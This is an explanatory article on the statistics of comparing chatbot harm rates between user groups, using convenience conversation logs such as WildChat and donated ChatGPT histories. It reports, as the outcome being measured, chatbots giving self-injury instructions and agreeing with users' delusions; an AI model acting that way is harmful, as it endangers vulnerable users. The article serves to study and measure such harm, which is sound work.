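# Comparing chatbot harm rates between user groups with conveniently available conversation logs

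## The question, and what "insufficient power" means

Chatbots sometimes give harmful replies, such as instructions for self-injury or agreement with a user's delusion. Developers, regulators and outside researchers all have reasons to want to know whether some groups of users get such replies more often than others. They usually study conversation logs, which record what users typed and what the chatbot answered. Most analysts can't choose their log, so they use one that a company has released or that users have donated.

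Suppose an analyst has a log of 100,000 chatbot conversations with teenagers and 900,000 with adults, and wants to know whether teenagers receive harmful replies more often. After labelling every conversation, the analyst counts 150 harmful ones among the teenagers' and 900 among the adults'. According to textbook accounts of sampling, convenience samples lack the statistical power to reveal differences between groups. Whether that is true of this log depends on what "power" means.

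### The terms

A harm rate is the share of conversations in which the chatbot gave a defined kind of harmful output. If that kind is telling users how to injure themselves, the teenagers' harm rate in this log is 150 in 100,000, or 0.15%, and the adults' is 900 in 900,000, or 0.10%. Analysts can count replies or users instead of conversations, but the rates will differ because someone who has fifty conversations has fifty chances to receive a harmful reply. A user group is a subset of users who share a trait, such as age, language, country or mental health.

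The rate ratio is one group's harm rate divided by another's. In this hypothetical example, 0.15% of teenagers' conversations and 0.10% of adults' are harmful, so the ratio is 1.5. The absolute difference is small, at five extra harmful conversations in every 10,000, but over a hundred million teenage conversations it would come to 50,000.

The million conversations are a convenience log, meaning that the analyst uses them because they were easy to obtain and nobody knows what chance any given conversation had of being included. A collection of chats from users who ticked a consent box is an example. The alternative is a probability sample, which Brick and Bailey (2024) define in *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* as one in which every unit in the population has a known, positive probability of selection. A developer could draw one by numbering all of last year's conversations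 and randomly selecting one in every thousand. According to Statistics Canada's *3.2.2 Probability sampling*, knowing these probabilities makes it possible to produce reliable estimates and draw statistical inferences about the population. An analyst can do the same arithmetic with a convenience log, but the results describe the log. Applying them to all users requires an assumption about how conversations got into it.

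Even a random sample will miss the true rate ratio somewhat by chance. A 95% confidence interval indicates how large this error might be. Over many repeated samples, intervals computed this way would contain the true value 95% of the time. For the full log, the interval around 1.5 runs from 1.26 to 1.78, if each conversation comes from a different user.

A significance test gives the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as wide as the observed one if the two groups had the same harm rate. By convention, analysts call a gap statistically significant when that probability is below 5%. For the full log, that probability is less than one in 100,000.

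Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size if that difference is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, which means accepting that one real difference in five will escape them. Suppose the true rate ratio is 1.5 and the analyst can get only a tenth of the log:

| | Full log | One tenth of the log |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers: harmful / all conversations | 150 / 100,000 | 15 / 10,000 |
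| Adults: harmful / all conversations | 900 / 900,000 | 90 / 90,000 |
| Rate ratio | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.26 to 1.78 | 0.87 to 2.59 |
| Power to detect a true ratio of 1.5 | about 99% | about one third |

Although the smaller log holds 100,000 conversations, a test on it would miss the difference about two times in three. Its interval includes 1, which would mean no difference between the groups, as well as ratios above 2.5. An analyst who reported "no significant difference between teenagers and adults" from that log would be correct but would have learned almost nothing. The two logs came from the same place by the same method, so convenience doesn't explain why power is 99% with one and about a third with the other.

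### Where the claim comes from

According to encyclopedia accounts, convenience samples characteristically have insufficient power to identify differences between population subgroups. The accounts cite a developmental psychology paper, Bornstein, Jager and Putnick's *Sampling in Developmental Science* (2013), which compares four ways of recruiting children and families for research. Population-based sampling draws a probability sample of the whole population. Convenience sampling takes whoever is available. Quota sampling sets a target number for each subgroup in advance, such as 150 boys and 150 girls, and fills the targets with whoever is available. Homogeneous sampling is convenience sampling limited to one kind of person, such as middle-class mothers.

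The paper evaluates each sampling strategy on several criteria, including cost, how well the results generalise, and whether the strategy yields enough power to detect differences between subgroups. Its summary table lists population-based and quota sampling, but not convenience or homogeneous sampling, as having that power.

For homogeneous samples, the claim is true by construction, because a study that recruited only middle-class mothers has no other class to compare them with. For convenience samples, it depends on the kind of study that developmental psychologists tend to run. A laboratory that recruits 120 families near its university gets whatever mix of people lives nearby. If nine of the families belong to one ethnic minority and four to another, we can't learn much about either group from any test. The claim seems fair as a description of such studies, but the encyclopedia version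 leaves out the setting and presents the problem as a property of the method.

*Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling* (Baker, Brick and colleagues, 2013) gives a general reason to distrust that move. The report, from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, concludes that it is "difficult if not impossible to ascribe properties that apply to all" methods of sampling without known probabilities. Convenience sampling is a narrower category, but it still includes samples as different as a psychologist's 120 families and a million chatbot conversations.

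### Quota sampling and group size

The entry for quota sampling matters most here because quota sampling is also a non-probability method. *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples*, a paper in Statistics Canada's survey journal, classes it as one and notes that it is widely used and can succeed under certain conditions. The interviewer with a target of 150 girls may take the first 150 who walk past, so no one can state any particular girl's chance of being selected. If non-random selection made a study lack power, quota samples would lack it too, but Bornstein, Jager and Putnick say they have it.

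A quota does let researchers control how many people each group contains. *Father and Sibling Involvement in Home Rehabilitation*, a study of infants in Bulawayo, Zimbabwe, used quotas for this reason. The researchers wanted to compare families with three patterns of caregiver involvement, which occurred in very uneven numbers in routine clinic attendance. They aimed for 150 infants per group to have 80% power to detect a medium-sized difference (0.4 standard deviations), and recruited 488 in all to allow for dropouts. The design was a hybrid because they picked participants at random within each quota, but the quotas set the group sizes used in the power calculation.

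A more accurate version of the claim under test is that convenience sampling leaves group sizes to chance, and small groups reduce statistical power. Two published convenience samples support this, one with sufficient power and one without.

*Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* fits the textbook warning. It reports a survey of 306 people who responded to a questionnaire on social media, few of them in the older age categories, and cautions that these small numbers make comparisons between subgroups less precise. For a weak association (0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect), it puts power at about 0.42 in the simplest kind of table and about 0.25 in a larger one. But this low power follows from the sample size, the strength of the association and the layout of the table, so a simple random sample of 306 people would have had the same power.

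A Brazilian study, *Small for gestational age and early childhood caries*, is a counterexample. It compared tooth decay in children who were small for their gestational age at birth with decay in other children. The researchers recruited the mothers at health centres during pregnancy because the state of Maranhão had no reliable record of pregnant women from which to draw a random sample. The paper calls this a convenience sample and reports a power of 95.76%, with 46 children in one group and 819 in the other. The standard formula for comparing two averages reproduces that figure from the two group sizes, the average number of decayed tooth surfaces in each group (0.40 and 1.69), the spread around those averages and the 5% significance threshold, without any information about how the researchers recruited the mothers.

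The averages used to calculate the 95.76% power look like the study's own results rather than values the researchers fixed beforehand. Many statisticians consider power calculated from observed results meaningless because it only restates those results. The example shows which quantities determine power, but it is much weaker evidence that this study had plenty of it.

A random sample can also include too few people from a small group. *Chapter 5 Sampling*, from an online textbook, gives the example of a simple random sample of 1,000 American adults. Asian Americans are about 6.3% of the US population, so the sample would contain roughly 63 of them, which might be too few to draw any conclusions about them as a distinct group. The textbook's remedy is stratified random sampling, in which the researcher samples each subgroup separately and can take extra people from the small ones. Bornstein,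 Jager and Putnick credit population-based sampling with the power to compare groups, but this, like their verdict on convenience sampling, depends on whether the groups in the sample are large enough.

### Too few harmful replies, and unequal selection

Because harmful replies are rare, a chatbot log can contain many conversations and still be too small. At a harm rate of 0.15%, the 10,000 teenage conversations in the smaller log above yield 15 harmful ones, and that count mostly limits what a test can detect. If the teenagers' rate were the same as the adults', the expected count would be 10, and counts with an average of 10 regularly reach 15 by chance. The analyst has too few harmful conversations, but can fix this by collecting more conversations of the same kind and can calculate beforehand how many are needed.

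Unequal selection is a different problem, and collecting more conversations does not fix it. It arises when harmful conversations are more likely to enter the log, relative to harmless ones, in one user group than in another. A classic example is the *Literary Digest* poll before the US presidential election of 1936. As Baker and colleagues recount, the magazine sent out 10 million straw-poll ballots, got 2.3 million back and predicted the wrong winner. With 2.3 million randomly chosen voters, chance would have moved the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The poll had enough power, but its respondents did not represent the electorate, and another million ballots from the same sort of people would not have reduced the error.

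Quotas control how many people of each kind are sampled, but not which ones, so the sample can still be biased. George Gallup called the 1936 election correctly with a quota sample, but in 1948 all three leading American pollsters used quotas and named the wrong winner. A review the following year found that the interviewers, who were free to choose whom to question within each quota, had picked people who were somewhat better educated and better off, which tilted the sample against Harry Truman.

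*Improving Generalizability of Developmental Research Through Increased Use of Homogeneous Convenience Samples* (Jager, Xia and colleagues, 2025) is a later study of this problem by the researchers who made the original claim, including Bornstein and Putnick. It used computer simulations of convenience samples that misrepresented the population's ethnic and economic make-up, and measured how far the resulting estimates of teenagers' school achievement differed from the true values. Samples confined to one sort of person gave appreciably less biased estimates than mixed ones, but the improvement was smaller for associations between variables than for averages. This matters for comparing user groups because a difference in harm rate between teenagers and adults is an association between age and harm. An analyst could still use part of the idea by comparing teenagers with adults within a single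 country or language, though restricting the log to a single age group would leave no groups to compare.

The full log of a million conversations shows that one problem can occur without the other. It has 150 harmful teenage conversations, a rate ratio of 1.5 and a tight confidence interval, so its power is ample by the usual standards. Now suppose that teenagers and adults have the same harm rate, 0.10%, but that worried parents forward alarming chats to whoever compiles the log, making a harmful teenage conversation one and a half times as likely to enter it as a harmless one. Harmful and harmless adult conversations are equally likely to enter. The log would then contain about 150 harmful conversations per 100,000 from teenagers and 100 per 100,000 from adults. The analyst would compute the same ratio of 1.5, interval of 1.26 to 1.78 and very small p-value, and could not tell from these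 numbers whether the harm rates differed or the forwarding had produced the difference.

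## Choosing the logs and identifying the user groups

The hypothetical log of a million conversations included every user's age, but no large public log does. How conversations got into a real log limits what its harm rate describes, and the information it includes about users limits which groups can be compared, so an analyst has to check both when choosing one.

### Free chatbots that publish their logs

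WildChat is a public log that researchers use heavily. Its compilers offered free access to OpenAI's models through a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, and asked visitors to consent to the release of their conversations. The first version held about a million conversations, and the current one, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. Each conversation includes a time stamp, the exact model, the user's country and state, and a hash of the IP address. The hash is a scrambled code that links conversations from the same internet connection without revealing the address.

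Kireyev (2026) explains in *RAW* that the public version of WildChat-4.8M omits content that a moderation filter flagged, while a fuller version, available on request, keeps it. The public version is therefore the wrong one for measuring harm. An analyst who counted toxic replies in it would mostly be counting the ones the filter missed. If the filter worked better in English than in Thai, Thai speakers would seem to get more toxic replies than English speakers even if they didn't.

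People who didn't want strangers to read their conversations had good reason to go elsewhere, and they probably include many people in distress. The Hugging Face page also attracted unusually technical visitors. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with random samples from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that programming made up 14.5% of conversations among WildChat's least active users, but 5.1% among Copilot's.

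Some of the "users" are automated scripts. Hicke and Tomlinson traced huge spikes in the later part of WildChat to prompts that used identical templates for tasks such as translation, and restricted their main analysis to conversations before September 2024. Scripts can skew comparisons between groups, because a script that sends 50,000 harmless translation requests from one country will lower that country's harm rate.

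The conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) also came from a free website, where visitors could chat with any of 25 models, or with two side by side, without registering. Accepting the terms of use counted as consent. Nearly half of the million conversations, 490,712, are with Vicuna-13B, an early open model. Only 7,304 are with GPT-4, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged a reply in 109 of those. An analyst comparing GPT-4's harm rate between user groups would therefore have only 109 flagged conversations to divide among the groups.

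Many visitors came to test the models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, with adversarial and explicit prompts concentrated near the start. Zheng and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted. They counted 210,479 IP addresses while collecting the data, but the released log has no user identifiers or time stamps.

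### Shared, donated and rated conversations

Most chatbots let users publish a conversation as a web link. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered conversations from five platforms by searching the Internet Archive for these links. A newer collection, *sharetrawl*, builds on ShareChat with links from code repositories, forums and social media. It covers nine platforms, and its maintainers add to it weekly.

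A conversation gets into these collections only if its user published it and the link then appeared somewhere searchable. Sharetrawl's maintainers warn that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous". This could raise the harm rate if users post a chatbot's appalling answers to mock them, or lower it if they keep embarrassing exchanges private. The second effect may be stronger in ShareChat, where Yan and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.2% of chatbot replies, against a published figure of 5.18% for WildChat. Different models and periods could also explain part of that gap.

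Donated transcripts come with the best information about users. Donors, who are usually paid, download their complete chat history, send it to researchers and answer questions about themselves. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) recruited donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, and calls the result a convenience sample. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses chats collected through Clickworker from 1,252 donors in the same four countries, with an average of 162 conversations per donor.

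Donated collections tend to leave out light users. *How People Use ChatGPT* accepted only active users, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* excluded donors who had sent ten messages or fewer. Teenagers are missing too, because Clickworker accepts only adults. So does Prolific, the survey site that *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used to recruit its donors.

The evidence on who agrees to donate is mixed. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compared 425 people who uploaded their Prolific history with the other 342 on the researchers' recontact list, and found little difference in how often they used ChatGPT. But a record of paid surveys is less personal than private chats, and all 767 people already belonged to a pool of established ChatGPT users. The comparison therefore can't show how people who donate chats differ from people who would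 never join such a pool. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that among users of the companion chatbot Character.AI, people with higher well-being were less likely to donate. That difference would affect a comparison of distressed users with others.

Small practical choices can also affect who ends up in a sample. In *AI-Assisted Submissions*, 71.2% of the people who took a separate survey were from the UK, compared with 40.4% of the donors, partly because the survey opened during the British morning.

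Users can also rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Providers hold most of these ratings, but ChatGPT users can export their own, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* paid donors an extra dollar to include them. Rated replies are a poor basis for a harm rate because users choose what to rate. A user may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that endorses their delusion. Adults and teenagers may also differ in how readily they complain. The nearest public equivalent is a set of 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in which users could vote for the better of two models' answers, but a preferred answer can still be harmful.

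Opt-in research pools combine several of these routes. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser plugin that lets people contribute their chats, and a pool of existing datasets that contains more than 2.3 million conversations with over 40 models. The pool includes WildChat, so combining the two would count many conversations twice. Its component datasets also recruited people in different ways, so an apparent difference between countries may instead reflect differences between datasets.

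### Random samples held by providers

Only a provider, or someone with access to its systems, can draw a probability sample of its traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson drew about 1,000 random Copilot conversations for each day from April to September 2024. The sample covers only the English-language interface and leaves out anyone who had used Copilot in the first three months of the year. They also drew about 250 users at each level of activity, from one active day to fifty or more. Heavy users make up a far larger share of this second sample than of the population, so any overall rate computed from it would need weighting.

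*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, OpenAI, 2026) estimated production rates from around 200,000 conversations per model and compared them with results from WildChat. Neither company released its conversations, so outsiders depend on the companies' published figures.

For a comparison of user groups, the last column below matters more than the size of the log.

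| Log | Conversations | Period | Chatbots | Information about users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-4.8M, public version | 3,199,860 | March 2023 to July 2025 | OpenAI models | Country, state, language, hashed IP address |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | April to August 2023 | 25 models | Language |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | April 2023 to October 2025 | Five platforms, 72% ChatGPT | Language |
| sharetrawl | 244,484 | Up to September 2026 | Nine platforms | Language |
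| Clickworker donations | 202,590 | Up to February 2026 | ChatGPT | Age, gender, country |
| Copilot daily samples | 175,061 | April to September 2024 | Bing Copilot | Anonymous user identifier |

The first four logs are open to outside researchers, some on request. An analyst could use any of them to compare languages, but only WildChat to compare countries. None of them includes users' age or mental health, so comparing teenagers with adults would require guessing users' ages.

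### How analysts learn who the users are

Asking users directly is usually the most accurate way to identify their group, but a survey only describes them on the day they answer it. The Clickworker histories go back to each donor's first conversation with ChatGPT. A donor who was 19 in February 2026 was 16 three years earlier, so labeling their whole history "adult" would put the conversations they had as a minor in the wrong group.

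A provider can use the birth date on the account to identify teenagers. Some teenagers enter a false one to get past an age limit, and some adults let their children use their accounts. How much these errors change the rate ratio depends on the sizes of the groups. In the earlier log, teenagers had 100,000 conversations and adults 900,000, with a rate ratio of 1.5. If 40% of the teenagers' conversations came from accounts with adult birth dates, the ratio would fall only to 1.47, because those 40,000 conversations would be a small share of the adult group. If 5% of the adults' conversations were misclassified as teenagers', the ratio would fall to 1.34, because they would make up almost a third of the teenage group.

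Both calculations assume that the errors are unrelated to harm. But the teenagers who lie about their age might be the ones who seek out explicit role-play. If their 40% of the conversations included 120 of the 150 harmful ones, the ratio would be 0.46, and teenagers would look safer than adults.

An IP address indicates a user's country, but people who use a virtual private network may appear to be somewhere else. IP addresses are also unreliable for telling users apart, because one person has different addresses at home and at work, and a whole school may share one. To remove shared networks from WildChat, Hicke and Tomlinson dropped addresses that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, and those with more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 addresses but about 677,000 conversations, a fifth of the log. Some of those addresses may have belonged to single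 heavy users, who could greatly affect a harm rate.

Software usually assigns the language tag, and programs disagree. Zheng and colleagues counted 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while Yan and colleagues list 65 for the same dataset. Errors matter most for languages with few conversations. If a program mistakes one in a thousand of 900,000 English conversations for Welsh, it adds 900 false Welsh conversations, which could easily outnumber the real ones. Even a correct tag identifies only the language of the conversation, not the user's language group, since many Welsh speakers write to chatbots in English.

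If a log has none of this information, an analyst can try to infer the trait from what users wrote, but must check the guesses against people whose traits are known. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) describes a suitable dataset, which pairs the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 donors with their survey answers on age bracket, gender and country. The analyst should check each trait separately, because a method that is accurate for country may be inaccurate for age.

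Names are hard to use instead, because compilers often replace them with placeholders to protect privacy, and a name that remains may belong to the user's friend or to a character in a story. Researchers who request access to sharetrawl must also agree not to infer sensitive personal data about the people in it, which seems to rule out guessing who has a mental illness.

### When the same text decides the group and the harm

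Inferring users' groups from conversation text makes the comparison circular if the words that put a user in a group also determine whether the conversation can count as harmful. This is a worse problem than inaccurate inference.

Suppose a log contains 100,000 conversations, of which 2,000 mention self-harm. The chatbot gives instructions for self-injury in 100 of those 2,000 and in none of the others. The analyst has no survey data, so they label users as "in distress" when their conversation mentions self-harm. The harm rate is then 5% for users labeled "in distress" and zero for everyone else.

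The analyst would get those figures whatever the true rate ratio was. The ratio would be 1 if people in distress raised the subject as often as novelists and nurses do and got the same answers, and about 10 if they raised it ten times as often. The labelling rule puts every conversation that could produce the harm into one group, so the result contains no information about how distressed people fare.

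Circularity can be harder to spot than this. A long conversation gives a classifier more clues to a user's age and gives the chatbot more chances to produce a harmful reply. If the classifier finds teenagers mainly in long conversations, the teenagers it finds will have a high harm rate per conversation even if the chatbot treats all ages alike. Some harms also depend on the trait by definition. Someone reading a transcript can recognise sexual role-play with a minor only if the user mentions being a minor, so teenagers who never state their age will seem to suffer no such harm.

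Analysts can avoid this problem by learning the user's trait from a source other than the conversation being judged, such as a survey answer or an account record. If the log has user identifiers, the same person's other conversations may also work.

### Replies, conversations or users

Suppose an analyst has reliable ages for 1,000 teenagers and 1,000 adults. Each group had 10,000 conversations, in which the chatbot gave 50,000 replies.

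| | Teenagers | Adults | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 100 of 50,000 (0.20%) | 20 of 50,000 (0.04%) | 5.0 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 50 of 10,000 (0.50%) | 20 of 10,000 (0.20%) | 2.5 |
| Users who got a harmful reply | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) | 0.5 |

The teenagers' harm rate is five times the adults' when measured per reply but half the adults' when measured per user. The difference comes from one heavy user, a teenager who received 91 of the teenagers' 100 harmful replies, spread over 41 conversations. Nine other teenagers and 20 adults received one harmful reply each. If the heavy user had 200 conversations and 2,000 replies in all, excluding that person would bring the teenager-to-adult ratios per reply, per conversation and per user to between 0.45 and 0.47.

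If the question is how much harmful text the chatbot gives teenagers, the analyst should keep this person in the data, because the 91 replies are real, and use the rate per reply. The rate per user shows how many people the chatbot has exposed to harm, which a parent or regulator may care about most. That rate also depends on how long the log follows each person, so the analyst should compare users over periods of equal length. Reporting all three rates makes a reversal like this one visible.

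Researchers can't identify heavy users in LMSYS-Chat-1M because the released log doesn't show which conversations came from the same person. Repeated use is common where it can be checked. In a pool of 36,410 GPT-4 conversations from WildChat, Kireyev found that 92.9% came from an IP address that appeared more than once. Repeated use reduces the amount of independent information in the log, which affects the sample-size calculation.

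In sharetrawl, a pair of language models flagged 6.15% of whole conversations. A similar pair flagged 2.98% of turns in the same collection. Part of the gap arises because one bad turn is enough to make a whole conversation count. A flagged turn can also be one the user wrote. Zheng and colleagues likewise called a conversation unsafe if the moderation tool flagged any message in it, including the user's, and arrived at about 5%. For GPT-4, they found 368 conversations with a flagged user message but only 109 with a flagged reply, so a harm rate should count only what the chatbot wrote.

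A unit of analysis can even leave out the replies that matter most. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how users respond to chatbot answers in ShareChat and WildChat, so they counted only answers that a user replied to. That suits their question, but in a study of harm it would exclude every harmful reply that upset a user so much that they left.

### Reports without a denominator

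Collections of incidents contain many harmful conversations, but they can't provide a harm rate because they don't include the total number of conversations. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), for example, analyses 185 first-hand and second-hand reports. If 60 reports in such a collection concerned teenagers and 120 concerned adults, the adults could still have the lower harm rate if they had ten times as many conversations overall. Parents might also report their children's experiences more readily than adults report their own.

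Full transcripts don't remove selection bias. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) obtained chat logs from 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Dividing the number of harmful replies in those logs by the total number of replies gives a rate among people chosen because they reported harm. Such logs are more useful for working out what a harmful reply looks like before searching for it in a larger log.

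### Facts to record before the analysis

Several features of a log are hard to reconstruct later, and some become tempting to reinterpret once the results are in. Before computing any rates, the analyst should write down:

- **Version:** the exact release and the download date. When someone asks sharetrawl's maintainers to remove a conversation, they also delete the older versions of the dataset, so a later researcher may be unable to obtain the same data.
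- **Route in:** what a user had to do for a conversation to enter the log, and whether that step might be more likely after a harmful reply.
- **Removals:** what the compilers or donors took out. Character.AI donors, for example, could redact passages before submitting them.
- **Chatbots and dates:** which models each user group talked to, and when. Flagged conversations in sharetrawl range from 2.28% on Perplexity to 10.37% on Grok, so a language whose speakers favour Grok could have a high rate for that reason alone.
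- **Group membership:** where each trait came from, when someone recorded it, and how many conversations lack it.
- **Users:** whether an identifier stands for an account, a device or an IP address, how many identifiers each group has, and what share of the conversations comes from the most active ones.
- **Unit:** what the analyst will count as one harmful case, and the total to divide by.

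## Calculating how many conversations a comparison needs

An analyst who knows what a log contains can calculate whether it is large enough for the comparison, ideally before labelling any conversations. The calculation uses the smallest rate ratio worth detecting, a rough guess at the harm rate, a significance threshold and a target power. It accounts only for chance, not for unequal selection into the log.

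### The basic formula

Suppose the true harm rates are 0.15% for teenagers and 0.10% for adults, as in the running example. The analyst wants 80% power to detect that difference with a two-sided test at the 5% significance level. Assume for now that the log holds n conversations from each group, each from a different user.

The observed difference between the two harm rates varies from sample to sample, and its standard error measures how much. For a group with harm rate p and n sampled conversations, the observed rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two groups' variances.

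If both groups had the same harm rate, the observed difference would exceed 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time, so the test counts anything larger as significant. A true difference of exactly that size would give only 50% power, because half of all samples would fall short of the threshold. To reach 80%, the true difference must lie a further 0.842 standard errors beyond it, since 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.842 standard errors below its centre. In symbols:

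p₁ − p₂ = 1.96 × SE₀ + 0.842 × SE₁

SE₀ is the standard error if both groups had the average rate, p̄, and SE₁ is the standard error at their actual rates. Solving for n gives the formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide to power calculations for medical researchers:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With harm rates of 0.0015 for teenagers and 0.0010 for adults, n is about 78,400 conversations per group, or 157,000 in all. The analyst should expect about 118 of the teenagers' conversations and 78 of the adults' to be harmful, roughly 200 altogether.

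Some studies use a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction and replaces 1.96 with 1.645. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention to reduce potentially inappropriate prescribing*, a hospital study of older patients, used a one-sided test and required 229 patients per group instead of the 291 a two-sided test would have required. For the chatbot log, a one-sided test would lower the requirement from 78,400 to about 61,800 per group, but it could not detect a higher harm rate among adults. An analyst who doesn't know in advance which group is worse off should use a two-sided test.

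### Why the number of harmful conversations matters most

When harm is rare, 1 − p is so close to 1 that it drops out of the formula. For two groups of equal size, the total number of harmful conversations required, D, then depends only on the rate ratio, R:

D ≈ 7.85 × ((R + 1) ÷ (R − 1))²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)². For a ratio of 1.5, D is 196 harmful conversations, whatever the harm rate. Finding that many takes about 7,750 conversations per group at rates of 1.5% and 1%, and about 785,000 per group at 0.015% and 0.01%. D falls to about 71 for a ratio of 2, and rises to about 640 for a ratio of 1.25 and about 3,500 for a ratio of 1.1.

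The precision of a group's measured harm rate depends mostly on its number of harmful conversations, because that count is uncertain while the total number of conversations is known. A count of rare, independent events has a standard deviation of about its own square root. If a group yields 150 harmful conversations on average, the count will typically differ from that average by about 12, or 8%.

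The same reasoning gives a formula that an analyst can work out from two counts. A count of d has a relative error of about 1/√d, which is also approximately the standard error of its logarithm. The logarithm of a rate ratio is the difference between two such logarithms, so their variances add:

SE(log ratio) = √(1/d₁ + 1/d₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of harmful conversations in the two groups. Logarithms suit ratios because they put a doubling and a halving equally far from "no difference". In the full log of a million conversations, d₁ and d₂ are 150 and 900, so the standard error is 0.088. Multiplying it by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of 1.19. Dividing and multiplying the ratio of 1.5 by that factor gives the interval reported earlier, 1.26 to 1.78.

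In *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, Wang (2020) proved more generally that the precision of estimates from a standard regression model for yes-or-no outcomes improves with the number of rare events rather than the size of the dataset. If the model's only predictor is membership of one of two groups, Wang's variance formula reduces to 1/d₁ + 1/d₂.

Wang also proved that discarding most of the harmless cases barely reduces precision, provided the remaining ones still far outnumber the harmful ones. This can save a lot of work when users' ages are hard to find. Once the analyst has found the 1,050 harmful conversations in the full log, they could look up ages for those and a random 20,000 of the harmless ones, instead of all one million conversations. The confidence interval would widen only from 1.26–1.78 to 1.25–1.79. Discarding harmless cases doesn't reduce the work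 of finding the harmful ones, because a random sample taken before labelling would lose most of them.

### When one group is much smaller

Logs seldom contain equal numbers of conversations from each group. If teenagers account for only 5% of them, the total required rises from about 157,000 conversations to about 760,000, because each group's standard error depends on that group's size. About 38,000 of these would come from teenagers, including 57 harmful ones, and 722,000 from adults, including 722 harmful ones.

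The number of teenagers' conversations limits the comparison, and collecting more from adults would barely help. In the sum 1/57 + 1/722, the teenagers' term is almost thirteen times the adults' term. Even with unlimited adult conversations, the analyst would still need about 35,700 from teenagers.

Formulas that agree for groups of equal size give different totals here. The event-count formula gives about 687,000 conversations. The formula in the prescribing study allows for unequal groups but uses a single standard error, calculated from each group's own rate, for both steps of the derivation, and it gives about 973,000 with a two-sided threshold. The figure of 760,000 is right for the usual test, which pools the two groups to set its threshold. That test would have about 88% power with 973,000 conversations, so that total is a reasonable target for an analyst who wants some margin.

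Showing that a small group is safer takes more conversations than showing that it is less safe, because a lower rate means fewer harmful conversations in the group that already has the fewest. If the teenagers' rate were two-thirds of the adults' 0.10%, instead of one and a half times as high, the comparison would need about 1.3 million conversations in total.

### Several conversations from the same user

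So far we have assumed that every conversation comes from a different user. In practice, many come from the same people, and a user who has had one harmful conversation is more likely than others to have another. For example, someone may keep returning to the same delusion with the same chatbot. Ten conversations from one teenager therefore provide less information about teenagers in general than ten conversations from ten teenagers.

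The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance. It is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations from the same user, or equivalently the share of the total variation that comes from differences between users. At 0, a user's conversations are no more alike than conversations from different users, and at 1, all of a user's conversations have the same outcome.

The effect on sample size follows from adding up variances. If each of a user's m conversations has variance v, and any two of them have correlation ρ, then their sum has a variance of mv from the individual conversations and m(m − 1)ρv from the pairs. Independent conversations would have contributed only mv. The design effect, the factor by which the required sample grows, is therefore:

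1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten conversations per user and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. Multiplying by 1.45 raises the number of conversations needed from 760,000 to about 1.1 million, and the more cautious estimate from 973,000 to about 1.4 million.

For a rare harm, even a correlation of 0.05 implies that the harm is strongly concentrated in some users. At an average harm rate of 0.1%, a user with one harmful conversation would have about a 5.1% chance of harm in any other, 51 times the average.

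Uneven use increases the design effect. If half the users had one conversation each and the other half had nineteen, the average would still be ten, but the heavier users would supply 95% of the log and the design effect would be about 1.86. An analyst can allow for this by replacing m with the average number of conversations per user, weighted by conversations instead of users, which is 18.1 in this example.

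Real logs can be far more clustered than this. Kireyev studied whether WildChat users carried on after a chatbot refused a request, and calculated standard errors with and without allowing for repeat users, identified by hashed IP address. In 14,966 GPT-4o conversations from 10,399 addresses, allowing for repeat users widened the confidence interval by about a fifth, a design effect of roughly 1.5, which is close to the hypothetical one above. In 29,936 GPT-3.5 conversations, it multiplied the standard error by 6.55 and the variance by about 43, so those conversations carried about as much information as 700 independent ones. The estimated effect there was 8.2 percentage points, and its interval widened from 6.0 to 10.3 to one that includes zero, −5.9 to 22.2.

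That set averaged only about three conversations per address, so a few very heavy users probably account for most of the increase. The outcome was users' behaviour rather than harm, and the estimates used complex weights, so the figure of 43 does not carry over to harm rates. It still suggests that guessing a design effect of 1.45 without checking is rash. LMSYS-Chat-1M lacks user identifiers, so Kireyev could only group near-identical prompts there, and doing so hardly changed the intervals.

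Analysts who count replies instead of conversations also face clustering within conversations. Biswas and Lin found an intraclass correlation of 0.207 for whether users questioned or disputed successive answers in the same conversation. If harmful replies were clustered to the same degree, the design effect with five replies per conversation would be about 1.8, before accounting for users with several conversations.

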